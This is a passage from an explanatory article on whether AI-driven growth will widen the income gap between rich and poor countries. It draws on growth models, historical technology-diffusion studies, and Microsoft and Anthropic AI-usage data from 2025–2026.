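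The scenario also depends on robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument is much less important without them. If AI automated office work and little else, developing countries could specialise in physical goods, since they have many young workers. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for the United States is consistent with this, since wages rise in the jobs that AI can't do. Countries that sell office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, might do worse.

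The result may be worse for poor countries than it looks, because it assumes that every country eventually gets the full boost. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, pointed out that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions. Electricity and effective computer use still have not fully spread in much of the world. If a poor country stops after automating half of its remaining human tasks while the leaders automate everything, it grows at about 8% a year and they grow at 18%. The ratio between their incomes then doubles about every seven years for as long as this continues, so a fixed delay cannot represent the widening gap.

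### Earlier technologies

In 1800, income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali, although the figure for Mali is a rough estimate from West African data. It is now about 25 times as high. The Industrial Revolution eventually made both countries richer, but for more than two centuries Britain's income per person grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster on average. In Latham-Proença's model, the growth rates of early and late adopters differ by more than ten points at the peak, so a similar divergence takes only a couple of decades.

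Newer technologies have reached poor countries sooner. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimated how long each took to arrive after its invention. Latham-Proença uses the spread between early and late countries as a guide to how far behind the leaders a poor country is likely to be:

| Technology | Average time to arrive | Early countries (10th percentile) | Late countries (90th percentile) |
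|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| All 25 technologies | 42 years | 8 years | 82 years |

The late countries were six to eight years behind the early ones for the three digital technologies. But Comin and Mestieri also found that countries differed more and more in how heavily they used a technology after it arrived. On average, non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this difference in use.

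Latham-Proença adds a few years to the six-to-eight-year lag to allow for lighter use, which gives the central figure of ten years. That is a reasonable approximation if poor countries eventually use AI as heavily as rich ones. The historical evidence suggests that many won't, which supports Andersen's objection more than it supports a fixed delay. The returns from AI may also be large enough for countries to adopt it faster than they adopted tractors or telephones. Higher returns would help most where firms lack a reason to invest, and much less where they lack foreign currency or a reliable power supply.

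Technologies spread slowly within countries too. In the twentieth century, economically important technologies took about 50 years to spread across American regions, even though the regions share a currency, a language and a legal system. AI chatbots are spreading much faster. Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that use of Claude per person would become equal across American states in two to five years if the recent trend continued. By March, according to The Decoder, it had raised the estimate to five to nine years, which is still far less than 50. But Anthropic extrapolated from a few months of data, and its estimate almost doubled from one edition to the next. The estimate also covers only one chatbot, which people can start using in minutes, whereas many older technologies required new equipment and training.

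### Who uses AI in 2026

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the company starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for how many people have other devices, use phones or lack internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has less data.

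Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) divides the world into the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South (mostly poorer ones). The second-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
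| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The divide between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has barely changed. In the second quarter, the number of users grew by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North. At the pace of the past year, the South would need about four years to reach the North's current level. That is a long time for software that people can often use for free, but much shorter than the ten-year delay in the growth model.

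The countries that build the best AI don't necessarily use it most widely. The United States ranked only 21st in AI use in the second quarter, with 33% of working-age people using it, while the United Arab Emirates had over 70%. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, reports that South Korea ranked 12th, with 40.6%.

Differences in the use of Claude are much larger. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times its expected share, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The Decoder reports that by March 2026 the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use after adjusting for population, up from 45% in the previous report. Australia then took first place, with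 more than six times its expected share (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

Anthropic's figures cover one company's product, which may be less popular than its rivals in some countries. They also compare individual countries at the extremes, while Microsoft's averages each cover half the world. But the two companies also measure different things. Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft measures how many people use AI at all. It would fit the historical pattern if poor countries were closer to rich ones in how many people use AI than in how much those people use it.

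### What use shows about output

Microsoft's measure counts a student who asks one question and a programmer who runs AI agents all day as one user each, so it reveals a lot about access but very little about production. Records of how people use Claude are somewhat more informative. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) finds that use follows the working week, which suggests that much of it is for work. But these records can't show whether anyone produced more as a result, or whether their employer sold the extra output.

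South Korea shows that AI use can grow much faster than measured output. Prokerala's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026) describes surveys by the country's central bank that covered more than 16,000 people over two years. The share of employees using generative AI rose from 51.8% to 66.5%, which is higher than Microsoft's figure partly because the bank surveyed only employees. Employees said AI cut the time they spent on tasks by 9.2%, up from 3.8% a year earlier. But the bank found no clear link between the time workers saved and increases in the amount or quality of their work.

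Workers may be using the time they save to rest, or companies may not yet have reorganised their work to benefit from it. Workers also estimated the savings themselves, and their estimates could be wrong. Still, the reported savings more than doubled while the number of users rose by less than a third. A count of users would not have shown most of that change, so user counts can understate the effects of AI as well as overstate them.

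If a rich country with good networks and many skilled workers has trouble turning AI use into output, poorer countries will probably find it at least as hard. Usage data can show that a country is falling behind in access, but not that it is keeping up in production.

### The case for catching up quickly

Poor countries don't have to pay to develop AI, because they can run open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. People can also use AI through existing phones and networks, much as African countries overtook the United States in the use of digital payments. But running AI across a whole business still costs money, and Coefficient Giving notes that the bills are becoming a problem even for rich American companies.

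AI could also supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack. If a chemical plant in Nigeria runs badly because there are too few chemical engineers, an AI that can do part of their job might help before universities train more. This would shorten the delay, which Latham-Proença's model treats as fixed. Weaker regulation or enforcement might also let some developing countries adopt AI sooner than rich countries with powerful unions and professional bodies.

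Language is a barrier that AI companies can remove themselves. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little written material for training AI, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. But Laos has since become one of the fastest-growing users, and its share of users rose 31% between June 2025 and March 2026. Twelve of the 15 fastest-growing economies over that period were in Asia, and Microsoft gives much of the credit to better performance in Asian languages. Its evidence is mostly that use grew around the time the models improved. In Japan, use grew quickly as models got better at Japanese, but new government policies also took effect.

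### The case against

By Microsoft's count, nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. In the Global South, 88.9% of people have electricity (98.1% in the North), 65.7% are online (90.1% in the North) and 48.2% have basic digital skills (70.1% in the North).

These figures help explain the difference in AI use. Dividing the share of AI users by the share of people online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Dividing by the share with basic digital skills lowers it to about 1.2. Internet access and skills both tend to rise with income, so this doesn't prove that they cause the difference. But it suggests that cheaper models alone won't remove it, because people without an internet connection gain nothing from even a free model.

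Studies by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also suggest that access isn't enough. A 2025 working paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, models how AI's effects depend on a country's industries, its preparedness to use AI, and its access to the necessary data and technology. The boost to growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would reduce the difference but probably not eliminate it. Coefficient Giving cites another IMF scenario, in which high adoption raises sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% in total over ten years. By comparison, developing countries that adopt AI immediately in Latham-Proença's model are 40% richer after ten years than they would otherwise be, while those that adopt late have not yet gained anything.

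Capital may be harder to get than AI. Automated farms and factories need expensive machinery, and a boom in rich countries would offer investors high returns. Money might then flow out of poor countries, raising their interest rates just when they needed to borrow.

Most worryingly, AI could close the route by which poor countries have caught up before. Andersen argues that the few that succeeded used low wages to break into export industries, then reinvested the earnings in machinery. If robots make clothes more cheaply in China than people do in Ethiopia, Ethiopia can't take that route. It wouldn't earn the income it needed to buy robots, so its delay in adopting them could lengthen as automation spread.

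Trade could still help in other ways. A boom in the leading economies would raise demand for the metals and energy that go into machines, and richer people would probably travel more. Coefficient Giving expects these opportunities to be limited. Countries with minerals or oil could use their export income to buy machinery, and the Gulf states are already well placed to do so. A poor country with few resources and no established export industry would have much less to sell.
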